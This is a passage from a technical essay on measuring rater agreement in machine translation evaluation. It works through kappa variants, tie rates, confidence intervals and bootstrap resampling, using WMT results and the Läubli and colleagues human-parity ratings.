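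WMT's own results show this effect. Excluding references, P(A) for ordinary European systems was 0.561 in 2011 and kappa was 0.320. In 2012 P(A) rose slightly to 0.568, but kappa fell to 0.284 because P(E) had risen from 0.355 to 0.396. Solving the P(E) formula for the tie rate gives a drop from about 21% to 13%. (Each value of P(E) also has a second solution, with ties on about half of all comparisons, but the 16.8% tie rate measured in 2010 makes the lower one far more likely.) Raters agreed about as often in both years, but with fewer ties they were more likely to agree by chance.

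Scott and Fleiss calculated P(A) and P(E) from the same verdicts. WMT calculated P(A) from only the repeated comparisons and estimated the tie rate used in P(E) from all comparisons. The larger set gives a more stable estimate, but the repeated comparisons may have a higher or lower tie rate than the rest.

The 2016 figures on self-consistency suggest how much this could matter. To measure how often raters agreed with their own earlier verdicts, the script counted ties in a smaller set of comparisons. The tie rate in that set was 31% for Czech to English and 5% for German to English, compared with 22% and 9% overall. If the comparisons repeated between raters had had the same tie rates as the smaller set, the kappa between raters would have been 0.26 instead of 0.24 for Czech to English, and 0.45 instead of 0.48 for German to English. These shifts are small, but they are as large as some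 of the year-to-year changes that readers might try to interpret.

### What "chance" should mean

The formulas for P(E) reflect a disagreement about whose chance agreement it should describe. It could describe people who ignore the translations and click at random, or two real raters with their usual habits whose verdicts happen to be unrelated. Bojar and colleagues took the second view, saying P(E) should reflect "the chance that two actual annotators would agree randomly".

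The advantage of assuming a random clicker is that P(E) stays at 1/3, so kappa changes only when P(A) does. Calculated this way, kappa rose slightly between 2011 and 2012, from 0.34 to 0.35 without references, while the pooled coefficient fell from 0.32 to 0.28. Some statisticians have also argued that equal probabilities are the best assumption when nobody knows in advance how often each category should occur. Artstein and Poesio reply that researchers can estimate the frequencies from the data afterwards.

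The random clicker is also hard to define, because annotators can ignore the translations in different ways that lead to different values of P(E). If they give each translation one of WMT's five ranks at random, P(E) is 0.36. If they put the five translations in a random order without ties, it is 0.50, and if they give every translation the same rank, it is 1. Choosing one of these as the standard requires an assumption about how careless annotators behave, which the organisers have no data to support.

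Pooled frequencies also have a weakness, because they depend on the material as well as the raters. If two systems produce translations of equal quality, careful raters will call many ties, and the formula treats this tie rate as a rater habit. The resulting P(E) is the agreement expected from raters who know how often each verdict occurs but nothing about the particular pair they are judging. This baseline is demanding, and it is sensible if the aim is to find out whether raters can tell one pair from another.

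The real-rater view has its clearest advantage when organisers assess individual raters. Suppose two people each repeat 70% of their own earlier verdicts, but one calls ties on 20% of comparisons and the other on 70%. With a P(E) of 1/3, both score 0.55. With chance terms based on their own tie rates, the first scores 0.53 and the second 0.35, because someone who often calls ties will repeat many verdicts by chance. Bojar and colleagues compare this to one psychic who correctly predicts half of all coin tosses and another who correctly predicts half of all die rolls.

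Individual shares are also appropriate here, even in a large crowd, because the question is about one person. Estimating that person's tie rate reliably takes more verdicts than a rater gives in one or two screens.

### When raters prefer the same system

The hardest question is how to estimate chance agreement when raters share a preference for one system. Ruth and Imran both preferred the new version most of the time. Cohen's formula, applied to the labels "new is better" and "old is better", counts this shared preference as a source of chance agreement and gives a kappa of 0.47. The tie-rate formula splits chance preferences evenly between the two versions, so with no ties, P(E) is 0.50 and kappa is 0.60. Both values come from the same verdicts and differ only because the formulas treat the shared preference differently.

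If the raters could guess which output came from the new version, there is good reason to discount agreement that comes from a shared preference for that version. Two people who expect the new version to be better and vote for it without reading will often agree, but their agreement gives no information about the outputs.

If the raters don't know which output is which, and the order on screen is random, the case for treating a shared preference as chance is much weaker. A rater can then favour the new version in 80% of comparisons only by responding to something in the text, though that might be a superficial feature such as length. Most evaluations are also mainly meant to find out whether one system is better than the other, so a formula that counts a shared preference for the better system as luck removes part of what the evaluation is meant to measure.

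Suppose, as an extreme case, that two raters each prefer system A on 95% of comparisons and system B on the other 5%, and their exceptions fall on unrelated items. They agree on 90.5% of comparisons. Kappa is 0 if chance agreement is calculated from labels that name the systems, and 0.81 if it is calculated as though preferences were split evenly. Both values are correct. The higher one reflects the raters' agreement that A is the better system, and the lower one reflects only chance agreement about which inputs B handles better. A company deciding which system to release needs the higher value, while researchers who want to use each verdict to train or test a model need the lower one.

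WMT used the even split because, with up to 20 systems in a task, "first better" has no consistent meaning across pairs. Pooling the directions would give a result that depended on how the systems were ordered, for example alphabetically. The organisers could have calculated a separate P(E) for each pair of systems, since even Turkish to English, with nine systems and 36 pairs, had about 270 comparisons per pair in 2016. This would have lowered kappa most in tasks where a few systems were much worse than the rest, because raters nearly always agree that a very bad translation is worse. The published values don't adjust for this easy agreement.

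A preference for a position on the screen needs different treatment. If two raters tend to choose whichever output appears first, and both see the outputs in the same order, they will agree for a reason unrelated to quality, and this will be treated as real agreement under an even-split estimate of chance. Randomising the order separately for each rater prevents this. The raters will then see opposite orders about half the time, and the same habit will push them towards opposite verdicts, so the problem will show up in the data as a lower P(A).

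## A full calculation on published ratings

In 2018, Microsoft researchers reported that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. Bilingual crowd workers had scored the machine and human translations one sentence at a time, and the scores did not differ significantly. *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018) tested the claim with professional translators, who judged whole articles as well as single sentences. The paper includes a table of verdicts for every pair of raters, so anyone can calculate kappa from the counts.

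### The design

Each rater saw two English translations of the same Chinese text, one by a professional translator and one by Microsoft's system, without knowing which was which. The rater chose the better one or called a tie. Four raters judged adequacy, meaning how well each translation expressed the Chinese source. Four others judged fluency, meaning which text was better English, without seeing the Chinese.

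The raters came from ProZ, a marketplace for freelance translators, and had 13.7 years of experience on average. Each received about $189 for judging 55 articles and 120 sentences. The team took the articles from the WMT 2017 test set, using only those originally written in Chinese. In five of the 55, the team scrambled one translation to catch careless raters, leaving 50 real comparisons. One fluency rater did badly on the scrambled articles, so the team discarded that person's verdicts on the articles and hired a replacement.

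Raters' adequacy judgments changed when they saw whole documents. On single sentences, they preferred the machine translation 50% of the time and the human translation 41% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On whole documents, they preferred the human translation 52% of the time and the machine translation 37%.

The document verdicts are also the better data for measuring agreement. The team dropped the sentence verdicts of four raters who had seen the same sentences in full articles, so only two raters remained for each question. All four raters for each question judged the same documents. (A follow-up by Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, describes two separate sets of documents with two raters each. That cannot be right for these data, since every pair of raters in the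 published tables has 50 documents in common.)

### Counting the agreements

The four fluency raters, whom Läubli and colleagues call A, B2, C and D, gave these verdicts on the 50 documents:

| Rater | Machine better | Tie | Human better |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 8 | 29 |
| B2 | 8 | 18 | 24 |
| C | 12 | 14 | 24 |
| D | 11 | 17 | 22 |
| **All four** | **44** | **57** | **99** |

Four raters form six pairs, and each pair has its own table. Here is the one for A and B2:

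| | B2: machine better | B2: tie | B2: human better |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: machine better** | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| **A: tie** | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| **A: human better** | 2 | 9 | 18 |

A and B2 agreed on the 5 + 5 + 18 = 28 documents on the diagonal. A agreed with C on 29 documents and with D on 30. B2 agreed with C on 23 and with D on 26, and C agreed with D on 28. Across six pairs of raters and 50 documents, that is 164 agreements out of 300, so P(A) is 0.547.

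When one rater preferred the human translation, another rater did too 63% of the time, compared with 40% for ties.

### Four values of kappa

The same 164 agreements give four different kappas, depending on the estimate of chance agreement:

| Estimate of chance agreement | P(E) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| All three verdicts equally likely | 0.333 | 0.320 |
| Tie-rate formula | 0.337 | 0.316 |
| Pooled verdicts, with the actual human–machine split | 0.375 | 0.275 |
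| Each rater's own shares (average of six Cohen's kappas) | 0.371 on average | 0.279 |

For the tie-rate formula, t is 57/200 = 0.285, and

P(E) = 0.285² + 0.715²/2 = 0.337

κ = (0.547 − 0.337) / (1 − 0.337) ≈ 0.316

This hardly differs from the result with equally likely verdicts, because nearly a third of the verdicts were ties.

The pooled estimate uses the real shares of all three verdicts:

P(E) = 0.22² + 0.285² + 0.495² = 0.375

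Chance agreement is higher than the estimate from the tie-rate formula because the raters preferred the human translation more than twice as often as the machine's, and the formula does not include this imbalance. Including it lowers kappa by about 0.04.

For Cohen's kappa, the calculation for A and B2 is

P(E) = 0.26 × 0.16 + 0.16 × 0.36 + 0.58 × 0.48 = 0.378

κ = (0.56 − 0.378) / (1 − 0.378) ≈ 0.293

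The six kappas range from 0.14 for B2 and C to 0.37 for A and D. Their average is slightly above the pooled value because the raters differ a little in how often they give each rating.

The software randomised which side each translation appeared on, so the raters' shared preference for the human translation did not come from a habit of choosing one side. The value 0.32 is therefore better suited to deciding which translator is better, while 0.275 is better suited to judging whether the raters agree on which documents the machine translated well.

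### The same calculation for adequacy

The adequacy raters, E, F, G and H, agreed on 146 of 300 pairs of verdicts, so P(A) was 0.487. Together they preferred the machine 74 times and the human translator 104 times, and rated them tied 22 times.

| Estimate of chance agreement | Fluency | Adequacy |
|---|---|---|
| All three verdicts equally likely | 0.320 | 0.230 |
| Tie-rate formula | 0.316 | 0.133 |
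| Pooled verdicts, with the actual split | 0.275 | 0.116 |
| Average of six Cohen's kappas | 0.279 | 0.131 |
| **Published by Läubli and colleagues** | **0.32** | **0.13** |

Of the four formulas, only the tie-rate formula gives both published values. Läubli and colleagues call their coefficient Cohen's kappa but say they calculated P(E) as WMT did, and the match confirms this.

The choice of formula matters more for adequacy than for fluency. Observed agreement was only six percentage points lower for adequacy, but the tie-rate formula more than halves kappa. Only 11% of the verdicts were ties, which raised chance agreement to 0.408.

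### A rater who never called a tie

The adequacy raters differed widely in how they used ties. On the 50 documents, E never called one, F called 15, G called four and H called three. Here are the verdicts of E and F:

| | F: machine better | F: tie | F: human better |
|---|---|---|---|
| **E: machine better** | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| **E: tie** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **E: human better** | 6 | 6 | 12 |

They agreed on 16 documents, so P(A) is 0.32. Cohen's chance term is

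P(E) = 0.52 × 0.20 + 0 × 0.30 + 0.48 × 0.50 = 0.344

and kappa is −0.024/0.656, or about −0.04. Their agreement was slightly worse than chance.

E gave no ties, so each of F's 15 ties was a disagreement. The two disagreed on 34 documents in total, so ties account for fewer than half of their disagreements. On the 35 documents where both chose a side, they chose the same one only 16 times.

E had the same problem with the other two raters. Across E's three pairings, both raters chose a side 128 times and matched on 64, or 50%. In the pairings among F, G and H, both raters chose a side 108 times and matched on 80, or 74%. Without E, the tie-rate formula gives a kappa of 0.26 for adequacy instead of 0.13. The higher value is not a fair replacement for the published one, since it leaves E out for disagreeing, but it shows that much of the disagreement came from one person.

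Läubli and colleagues suggest that raters' different use of ties helps explain the lower kappa for adequacy. The counts give this limited support. For fluency, 103 of the 136 disagreements were between a tie and a preference, and in the other 33 the two raters preferred opposite translations. For adequacy, 62 of the 154 disagreements involved a tie and 92 were opposite preferences. The more frequent opposite preferences would have lowered kappa for adequacy even if all the raters had used ties in the same way.

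A rater's use of ties can also change with the material. Rater F called ties on 30% of documents but 15% of sentences, while fluency rater A went from 16% of documents to 31% of sentences. A rater's tie rate on one task is therefore a poor guide to their tie rate on another.

### A simple interval, and why it is too narrow

The fluency kappa comes from a sample of documents, and another 50 articles would have given a somewhat different value. The simplest standard error treats each of the N pairs of verdicts as a separate observation:

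SE = √(P(A)(1 − P(A))/N) / (1 − P(E))

With P(A) = 0.547, N = 300 and P(E) = 0.337, the standard error of kappa is 0.0287/0.663, or about 0.043. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of kappa, from 0.23 to 0.40.

Cohen published this formula with kappa in 1960. Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt (1969), in *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa*, showed that it rests on contradictory assumptions and usually gives too large a standard error for two raters. In their example, with 200 cases and a kappa of 0.43, the correct formula reduces the standard error from 0.062 to 0.054. For E and F, it reduces the standard error from 0.101 to 0.085 and gives an interval for kappa from −0.20 to 0.13. Because this interval includes zero, the kappa of −0.04 is not evidence that E and F were using the verdicts in opposite ways.

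With four raters there is a more serious error in the other direction. The 300 pairs of verdicts come from only 200 verdicts on 50 documents. If A agrees with C on a document, and C agrees with D, then A must also agree with D. Agreements also tend to cluster because some documents contain an obvious mistake that all four raters notice, while others are hard for everyone.

The size of the effect depends on how the verdicts split on each document, which the tables for pairs of raters don't show. Here is one division of the 50 documents that would produce 164 agreements:

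| Split among the four raters | Agreeing pairs per document | Documents | Total agreeing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 6 | 13 | 78 |
| 3–1 | 3 | 20 | 60 |
| 2–2 | 2 | 9 | 18 |
| 2–1–1 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| **Total** | | **50** | **164** |

The share of agreeing pairs would then have a standard deviation of 0.296 across documents. Dividing by √50 gives 0.042, and dividing again by 1 − P(E) gives a standard error for kappa of 0.063. The interval would run from 0.19 to 0.44, which is almost half as wide again as the simple one. (The uncertainty in P(E) adds very little here, because the tie-rate formula is nearly flat when ties are close to a third of the verdicts.)

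Common software can make the same mistake. *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* (Gwet, 2020) reports that SPSS and other packages use a formula from 1979 that is valid only for testing whether agreement is zero. For the fluency documents, this formula gives a standard error of 0.042 for Fleiss's kappa, almost the same as the simple formula gives. In Gwet's simulations with 50 items and a true kappa of 0.56, the 95% intervals from the 1979 formula contained the true value only 56% of the time.

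Gwet's replacement gives each item its own contribution to kappa:

κᵢ = (Pᵢ − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)) − 2(1 − κ)(Eᵢ − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

Pᵢ is the share of rater pairs that agreed on item i. Eᵢ is the average, over the verdicts the item received, of each verdict's pooled share. For example, a fluency document with three votes for the human translation and one tie would have Eᵢ = (3 × 0.495 + 0.285)/4 = 0.44. The second term corrects for estimating P(E) from the same items. The standard error is the standard deviation of the κᵢ divided by the square root of the number of items. With this formula, 95% of Gwet's intervals contained the true value for 50 items, and 93% did for ten.

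### Resampling whole documents

Most evaluators can avoid the formulas by using a bootstrap, which estimates how much a statistic would vary by recalculating it on random samples of the data. For the fluency ratings, a program draws 50 documents at random from the original 50, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Each document keeps all four of its verdicts. The program recalculates P(A), the tie rate and kappa, and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the resulting kappas is the 95% confidence interval.

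Resampling needs to keep the four verdicts together. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016) tested an established procedure for Krippendorff's alpha in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*. The procedure resamples individual pairs of ratings and holds chance disagreement fixed. In simulations with 100 items, its 95% intervals typically contained the true value only about 60% of the time. When they resampled whole items, coverage was close to 95% and improved as the number of items rose from 50 to 200.

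Their real example has the same shape as the fluency data, with four pathologists judging 50 breast cancer samples. Fleiss's kappa was 0.52 for one four-level score. The standard formula gave an interval from 0.45 to 0.60, and resampling the samples gave 0.38 to 0.64.

The bootstrap should resample whatever unit the researchers sampled. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of errors in medical AI responses, selected text for repeated annotation by section, so it resampled sections for its agreement figures. *Visible AI assistant outputs in psychosocial risk management* had several ratings per conversation and resampled conversations. Läubli and colleagues sampled articles for the document task, so the article is the right unit.

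The same care applies when comparing two kappas. The fluency and adequacy values, 0.32 and 0.13, are about 2.8 standard errors apart if all 300 pairs count as independent. If both standard errors grow as much as the one in the illustration, the gap shrinks to about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The two sets of ratings also cover mostly the same articles. *Comparing dependent kappa coefficients obtained on multilevel data* (Vanbelle, 2017) provides a method for kappas that share items, with a free R package called multiagree.

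### Raters are a sample too

Resampling documents shows how much kappa would vary with the same four translators and other articles. Kappa could also differ with another four translators, and this variation can matter just as much. Gwet (2008), in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters*, examined nine psychologists' ratings of 40 images, which had a kappa of 0.62. Leaving out one psychologist raised it to 0.69, and leaving out any two gave values from about 0.59 to 0.72.

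With only four raters, the effect can be larger. Leaving out each fluency rater in turn gives tie-rate kappas from 0.27 to 0.36. For adequacy, they range from 0.03 without rater G to 0.26 without rater E, so the published 0.13 depends heavily on which raters took part.

Researchers can include this source of uncertainty by resampling the raters as well as the items, as in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026). When the program draws the same rater twice, it has to skip the comparison between the two copies, since they always agree. Four raters are too few for a precise result. Gwet's formulas for the combined uncertainty require every rater to judge every item, which was true of the documents here but not of WMT's rankings. A study with few raters can at least publish the kappa for each pair of raters alongside the overall value.

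### What to report with kappa

Many studies publish too little to check their results. Zapf and colleagues looked at 52 articles in leading epidemiology journals that reported kappa or alpha, and 18 of them gave no confidence interval. Of the rest, only two said they had used a bootstrap.

Läubli and colleagues published percentage agreement and kappa for each condition, such as 55% and 0.32 for the fluency documents. These rounded figures aren't precise enough to identify the formula, because they fit any P(E) from about 0.33 to 0.35. The pooled counts narrow the possibilities, and the tables for each pair of raters are enough for every calculation above except the document-level interval, which requires the individual ratings. The team released those in a public repository, *Has Neural Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018).

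A full report of the fluency result could say: "Four professional translators each judged the same 50 documents. They agreed on 164 of 300 pairs of verdicts, so P(A) = 0.547. They preferred the machine translation 44 times and the human translation 99 times, and called 57 ties. With P(E) = 0.337 from the tie-rate formula, κ = 0.32." An interval should follow, with a note that it comes from resampling documents. The report should also include a short table of each rater's verdicts, because the pooled counts don't show that rater E never called a tie.

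The number of ties is the most important count to include in a report of pairwise comparisons. In *DiRAFT* (Zhang, Gao and Shiao, 2026), two people compared AI-written transcripts of calls with investors, with ties allowed, and agreed on 55% to 59% of pairs. That level of agreement can give a kappa near 0.1 or above 0.3, depending on the tie rate.

Some researchers also report a second coefficient that estimates chance agreement differently. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a study of translated benchmarks, had three annotators label 100 items in each language. For one language, all three agreed on 84% of items and pairs of annotators agreed on 89%, but Fleiss's kappa was only 0.25, with an interval that included zero. Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa, was 0.88. AC1's estimate of chance agreement falls as one label becomes more common, while Fleiss's rises, so the two coefficients differ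 most when nearly all the labels are the same. Using AC1 makes little difference for the fluency documents, where it is 0.34. For adequacy, AC1 is 0.28, about twice the published kappa.

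## What the translation shared tasks reported

The fluency kappa of 0.32 is ordinary for people comparing translations. WMT's yearly averages from 2012 to 2016 were between 0.26 and 0.41, and they are the main evidence for the common expectation that pairwise ranking gives a kappa of about 0.3. The organisers changed the raters, languages and software during those years, so comparing years takes some care.

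### Why WMT chose ranking

In the mid-2000s, evaluators usually scored each translation out of five for adequacy and for fluency. Adequacy ran from "none" of the reference translation's meaning to "all" of it, and fluency from "incomprehensible" to "flawless English". *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2007) compared these scales with two kinds of ranking, in which raters ranked either up to five translations of a whole sentence or only the translations of a highlighted phrase within it. More than 100 people took part. The software drew 40% of the items from a pool that all raters shared, and showed each rater 10% of their items twice.

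| Format | P(A) between raters | Kappa between raters | Kappa with own earlier verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency, five-point scale | 0.400 | 0.250 | 0.537 |
| Adequacy, five-point scale | 0.380 | 0.226 | 0.468 |
| Ranking sentences | 0.582 | 0.373 | 0.623 |
| Ranking phrases | 0.693 | 0.540 | 0.738 |

The kappa values for the scales and the rankings are not directly comparable. The organisers set P(E) at 1/5 for the scales and 1/3 for the rankings, and a five-point scale treats a 4 and a 5 as a full disagreement even if both raters would put the translations in the same order. They therefore also converted the scores into comparisons, recording only which of two translations scored higher. Kappa rose to 0.281 for fluency and 0.307 for adequacy. Kappa for sentence ranking was still higher, but by 0.07 to 0.09 instead of 0.12 to 0.15.

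The researchers blamed the vagueness of the scales. Nobody had told the raters how many grammatical errors separate one level of fluency from the next, so they made up their own rules or used the scale to rank the translations. Scoring was also slower, at 26 seconds per sentence against 20 for ranking. The next year, Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2008) explained in *Further Meta-Evaluation of Machine Translation* that they had dropped the two scales as too slow and inconsistent.

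Ranking phrases produced the best agreement and took only 11 seconds, but by 2012 the organisers based their official results on whole sentences. Judging a phrase is easier than judging a sentence. The software also used only phrases it could match in every system's translation, which the 2008 report warned might favour phrases that are easy to align. A format can therefore have a higher kappa because it leaves out the difficult part of the judgment.

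### The yearly averages

In their 2016 report, Bojar and colleagues listed the kappas for each translation direction since 2012. The next table gives the averages they reported and the lowest and highest kappas for any direction.

| Year | Mean kappa between raters | Range | Mean kappa with own earlier verdicts | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 0.330 | 0.272–0.385 | 0.407 | 0.360–0.454 |
| 2013 | 0.260 | 0.168–0.299 | 0.479 | 0.290–0.578 |
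| 2014 | 0.367 | 0.302–0.427 | 0.522 | 0.344–0.629 |
| 2015 | 0.405 | 0.317–0.549 | 0.595 | 0.426–0.801 |
| 2016 | 0.357 | 0.244–0.484 | 0.529 | 0.352–0.621 |

The five average inter-rater kappas have a mean of 0.34, so "about 0.3" is slightly low. Of the 44 values for individual translation directions, 34 lie between 0.2 and 0.4, nine are higher and one is lower.

Kappa varies more between translation directions within a year than the averages vary between years, and it can change a lot for a single direction. Czech to English fell from 0.458 in 2015 to 0.244 in 2016. The organisers suggested that the larger number of raters and comparisons made a drop plausible, and noted that the Czech tasks included a group of very similar systems entered for a separate competition. The kappa for one direction in one year could differ from WMT's typical agreement by 0.1 or more.

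Overall, raters agreed with themselves more than with one another in every year, but the average kappa for self-consistency was still only about 0.5. The exception was German to English in 2014, where kappa was 0.368 between raters and 0.344 for self-consistency, most likely because few comparisons were repeated. When the organisers recalculated self-consistency for Spanish to English in 2012, they got a perfect 1.000, which they attributed to having very little data.

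### Figures that don't match

The average for 2012 depends on which report a reader opens. In the original, Callison-Burch and colleagues gave 0.284, which they calculated from all the comparisons together. The later tables give 0.330, the mean of six directions. The change has three causes, and the original values for each direction make it possible to separate them:

| 2012 agreement between raters | Kappa |
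|---|---|
| Original, all comparisons pooled | 0.284 |
| Original, mean of eight directions | 0.266 |
| Original, mean of six directions, without Spanish | 0.288 |
| Recalculated, mean of the same six directions | 0.330 |

Leaving out Spanish raises the mean because its two directions had low kappas, 0.222 and 0.176, but most of the increase comes from the recalculation. The organisers changed their annotation software in 2013 and calculated agreement slightly differently afterwards, so they recalculated the earlier years' figures to match.

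Self-consistency for 2012 instead fell from 0.455 in the original report to 0.407 in the later table. For German to English, it fell from 0.554 to 0.392. Self-consistency exceeded agreement between raters by 0.17 in the original figures and by 0.08 in the recalculated ones. The recalculated values are better for comparing 2012 with later years, but the original report also gives P(A) and P(E) for each direction, so readers can check the kappas.

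Agreement fell less between 2011 and 2012 than the 2012 report suggests. Callison-Burch and colleagues compared their kappa of 0.284 with 0.375 for 2011 and said agreement was somewhat lower, but the 2011 figure included the hidden references. Without them it was 0.320. In *Findings of the 2014 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation*, Bojar, Buck and colleagues (2014) acknowledged that references had probably inflated the 2011 scores.

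Kappas from before 2011 are not directly comparable with later ones, because the organisers still set P(E) at 1/3. Kappa for ranking sentences fell from 0.373 in 2007 to 0.284 in 2012, while observed agreement fell only from 58.2% to 56.8%. With the old P(E), the 2012 kappa would be 0.35, so about three quarters of the fall comes from the change in P(E).

Smaller inconsistencies matter mainly to people who reuse the numbers:

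- The eight values listed for 2013 have a mean of 0.251, not the printed 0.260.
- The 2014 mean includes two Hindi directions that the 2016 table leaves out. Without them it is 0.358.
- For English to German in 2015, the 2016 report has 0.423 in its table and 0.434 in its text. The printed mean fits 0.423.
- For Romanian and Turkish, the 2016 table and the data repository assign the two kappas to opposite directions. The Turkish values are almost the same, 0.322 and 0.319, but the Romanian ones are 0.379 and 0.341. The overall mean is the same either way.

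### Crowd workers and the 2013 dip

The low average for 2013 has a specific cause. Paid workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, had joined the evaluation in 2012, and in 2013 they supplied about two thirds of the comparisons. The 2014 report gives separate kappas for the two groups:

| Direction, 2013 | Researchers | Crowd workers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
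| Czech to English | 0.342 | 0.279 | 0.244 |
| English to Czech | 0.408 | 0.075 | 0.168 |
| German to English | 0.443 | 0.324 | 0.299 |
| English to German | 0.457 | 0.239 | 0.267 |
| French to English | 0.405 | 0.321 | 0.275 |
| English to French | 0.434 | 0.237 | 0.231 |
| Russian to English | 0.315 | 0.324 | 0.278 |
| English to Russian | 0.416 | 0.207 | 0.243 |
| **Mean** | **0.40** | **0.25** | **0.25** |

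Researchers alone had an average kappa of 0.40, the same as the best later year. In five of the eight directions, the kappa for everyone together is lower than the kappa for researchers or crowd workers alone. This can happen when researchers and crowd workers agree with each other less often than they agree within their own groups, which suggests that the two groups judged by partly different standards.

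Higher agreement among the researchers doesn't prove they were the better judges. They may have noticed the same kinds of error because they built translation systems. But the organisers had no way to make the crowd's verdicts match, and from 2014 they relied on researchers taking part in the shared tasks and on trusted friends of the community. The number of comparisons fell from 942,840 to 328,830. A new ranking method, adapted from one that rated players on the Xbox Live gaming service, let them separate the systems with less data.

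### Scores from 0 to 100

WMT stopped relying on kappa when the organisers went back from ranking translations to scoring them. They tried out direct assessment alongside the rankings in 2016 and used it for the official results from 2017. In the 2016 trial, a rater saw one machine translation with the reference and marked on a sliding scale, equivalent to 0 to 100, how well it expressed the reference's meaning. A system's results therefore no longer depended on which other systems' translations appeared on the same screen.

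Kappa needs categories that two raters can match exactly. On a scale of 0 to 100, scores of 71 and 72 would count as a disagreement, just like scores of 5 and 95. Bojar and colleagues therefore stopped measuring agreement with kappa in this part of the evaluation and filtered the raters by consistency.

For the filter, the software copied some translations, damaged each copy by replacing a run of words with a random phrase from elsewhere, and hid both versions among the 100 translations in a task. If a rater did not score the damaged copies significantly lower than the originals, the organisers discarded all of that rater's scores. Of the 1,307 crowd workers who scored adequacy, 735 passed, and the number of usable scores fell from 341,520 to 168,000. The organisers then adjusted for generous and harsh raters by subtracting each rater's average and dividing by the standard deviation of their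 scores.

The filter removes people who click at random, but it doesn't measure how far the remaining raters agree. Noticing a nonsensical phrase is much easier than choosing between two decent translations. The organisers also reported that 717 of the 735 raters (98%) showed no significant difference between their first and second scores for identical translations. This is weak evidence of consistency because the test they used, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, detects a general shift up or down. A rater who gave one translation 30 and then 70, and another 70 and then 30, would show no overall shift.

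### Measures that replaced kappa

Researchers can compute kappa on a 0–100 scale by counting two scores as a match when they are within a set number of points of each other. *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2013) used kappa for continuous scales and found that quality control raised raters' agreement with their own earlier scores by up to 0.101.

With a tolerance, P(E) depends on both the tolerance and the spread of the scores. Two scores chosen evenly at random from the whole scale fall within d points of each other with probability

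P(E) = 1 − (1 − d/100)²

If two raters' scores are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 100, the chance that they fall within 10 points of each other is 0.19, and the chance that they fall within 25 points is 0.44. If the scores are instead spread evenly between 80 and 100, as they might be for good systems, the chance of a match within 10 points rises to 0.75. A kappa that assumes an even spread over the whole scale would then give the raters credit for agreement that anyone would reach by scoring near the top.

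Rank correlation needs no tolerance, because it uses only the order in which each rater puts the translations. Kendall's tau takes every pair of translations and subtracts the share that the two raters order differently from the share that they order the same way. The 2012 organisers used it to compare automatic metrics with people, leaving out pairs that a person had tied. When there are no ties,

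τ = P(A) − (1 − P(A)) = 2P(A) − 1

which is also the formula for kappa when P(E) is 1/2. Raters who order 70% of pairs the same way have a tau of 0.40. Comparing that with one of WMT's old kappas of 0.40 would be misleading, since those included ties.

WMT's raters now mark errors before a passage is scored. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), they highlight each error, label it minor or major, and then give the passage a score from 0 to 100. In MQM, they also sort each error into a category, and a formula calculates the score. Agreement on the marks can be measured word by word, but most words are correct, so raw agreement is high even when raters mark different words. Suppose two raters each mark five words in a 100-word passage and have two of them in common. They agree on 94 words, but chance agreement is 0.905, so kappa is only 0.37. Reporting that each rater marked 40% of the words the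 other marked is often more informative.

### Agreement at WMT in 2025 and 2026

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) measured agreement with the Pearson correlation, which shows how closely two raters' scores rise and fall together. Everyone who judged a language pair completed the same control task, and the organisers averaged the correlations between raters on it. They dropped the damaged translations, citing cost and low reliability.

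| Language pair (ESA) | Raters | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 3 | 0.96 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 4 | 0.85 |
| English to Icelandic | 5 | 0.69 |
| English to Italian | 7 | 0.51 |
| English to Russian | 6 | 0.36 |
| English to Japanese | 40 | 0.28 |
| English to Chinese | 39 | 0.23 |
| English to Maasai | 4 | 0.17 |

The organisers reported correlations for 12 language pairs, with a median of 0.52. English to Czech and Czech to German had only one rater each, so agreement could not be measured. Neither the raters' speed nor the number of errors they marked predicted how well they agreed.

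A correlation of 0.3 doesn't mean the same thing as a kappa of 0.3. Pearson correlation ignores how generous each rater is, so a rater who always scores 20 points below a colleague still has a correlation of 1 with them. It also depends on how much the translations vary in quality. For Maasai, even the best system averaged 11.5 out of 100. If nearly every translation is bad, small differences in judgment can outweigh the differences in quality, and the correlation will be low even among careful raters. So WMT's current figures can't show whether raters agree more or less than they did in the ranking years.

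Finding enough raters is likely to get harder. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026), the announcement of the 2026 competition, lists up to 20 language pairs, including English into Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi. The conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page gives the resulting report the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". In a contrastive evaluation, raters usually see competing translations of the same text side by side, as they did in the ranking years. Researchers can convert scores collected that way into pairwise comparisons, as the 2007 team did, and again calculate kappa.

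## Why pairwise ranking gives kappas near 0.3

Raters with a kappa of 0.3 agree more often than the number suggests. If they call ties on 20% of comparisons, the tie-rate formula gives a P(E) of 0.36, so

P(A) = 0.36 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.36) ≈ 0.55

and they give the same verdict on about 55% of comparisons. If they can't call ties, P(E) is 0.50 and they agree on 65%.

### From accuracy to kappa

Suppose raters must choose between two outputs, and a share p of them prefers the first. Two raters picked at random both prefer the first with probability p² and both prefer the second with probability (1 − p)², so they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)².

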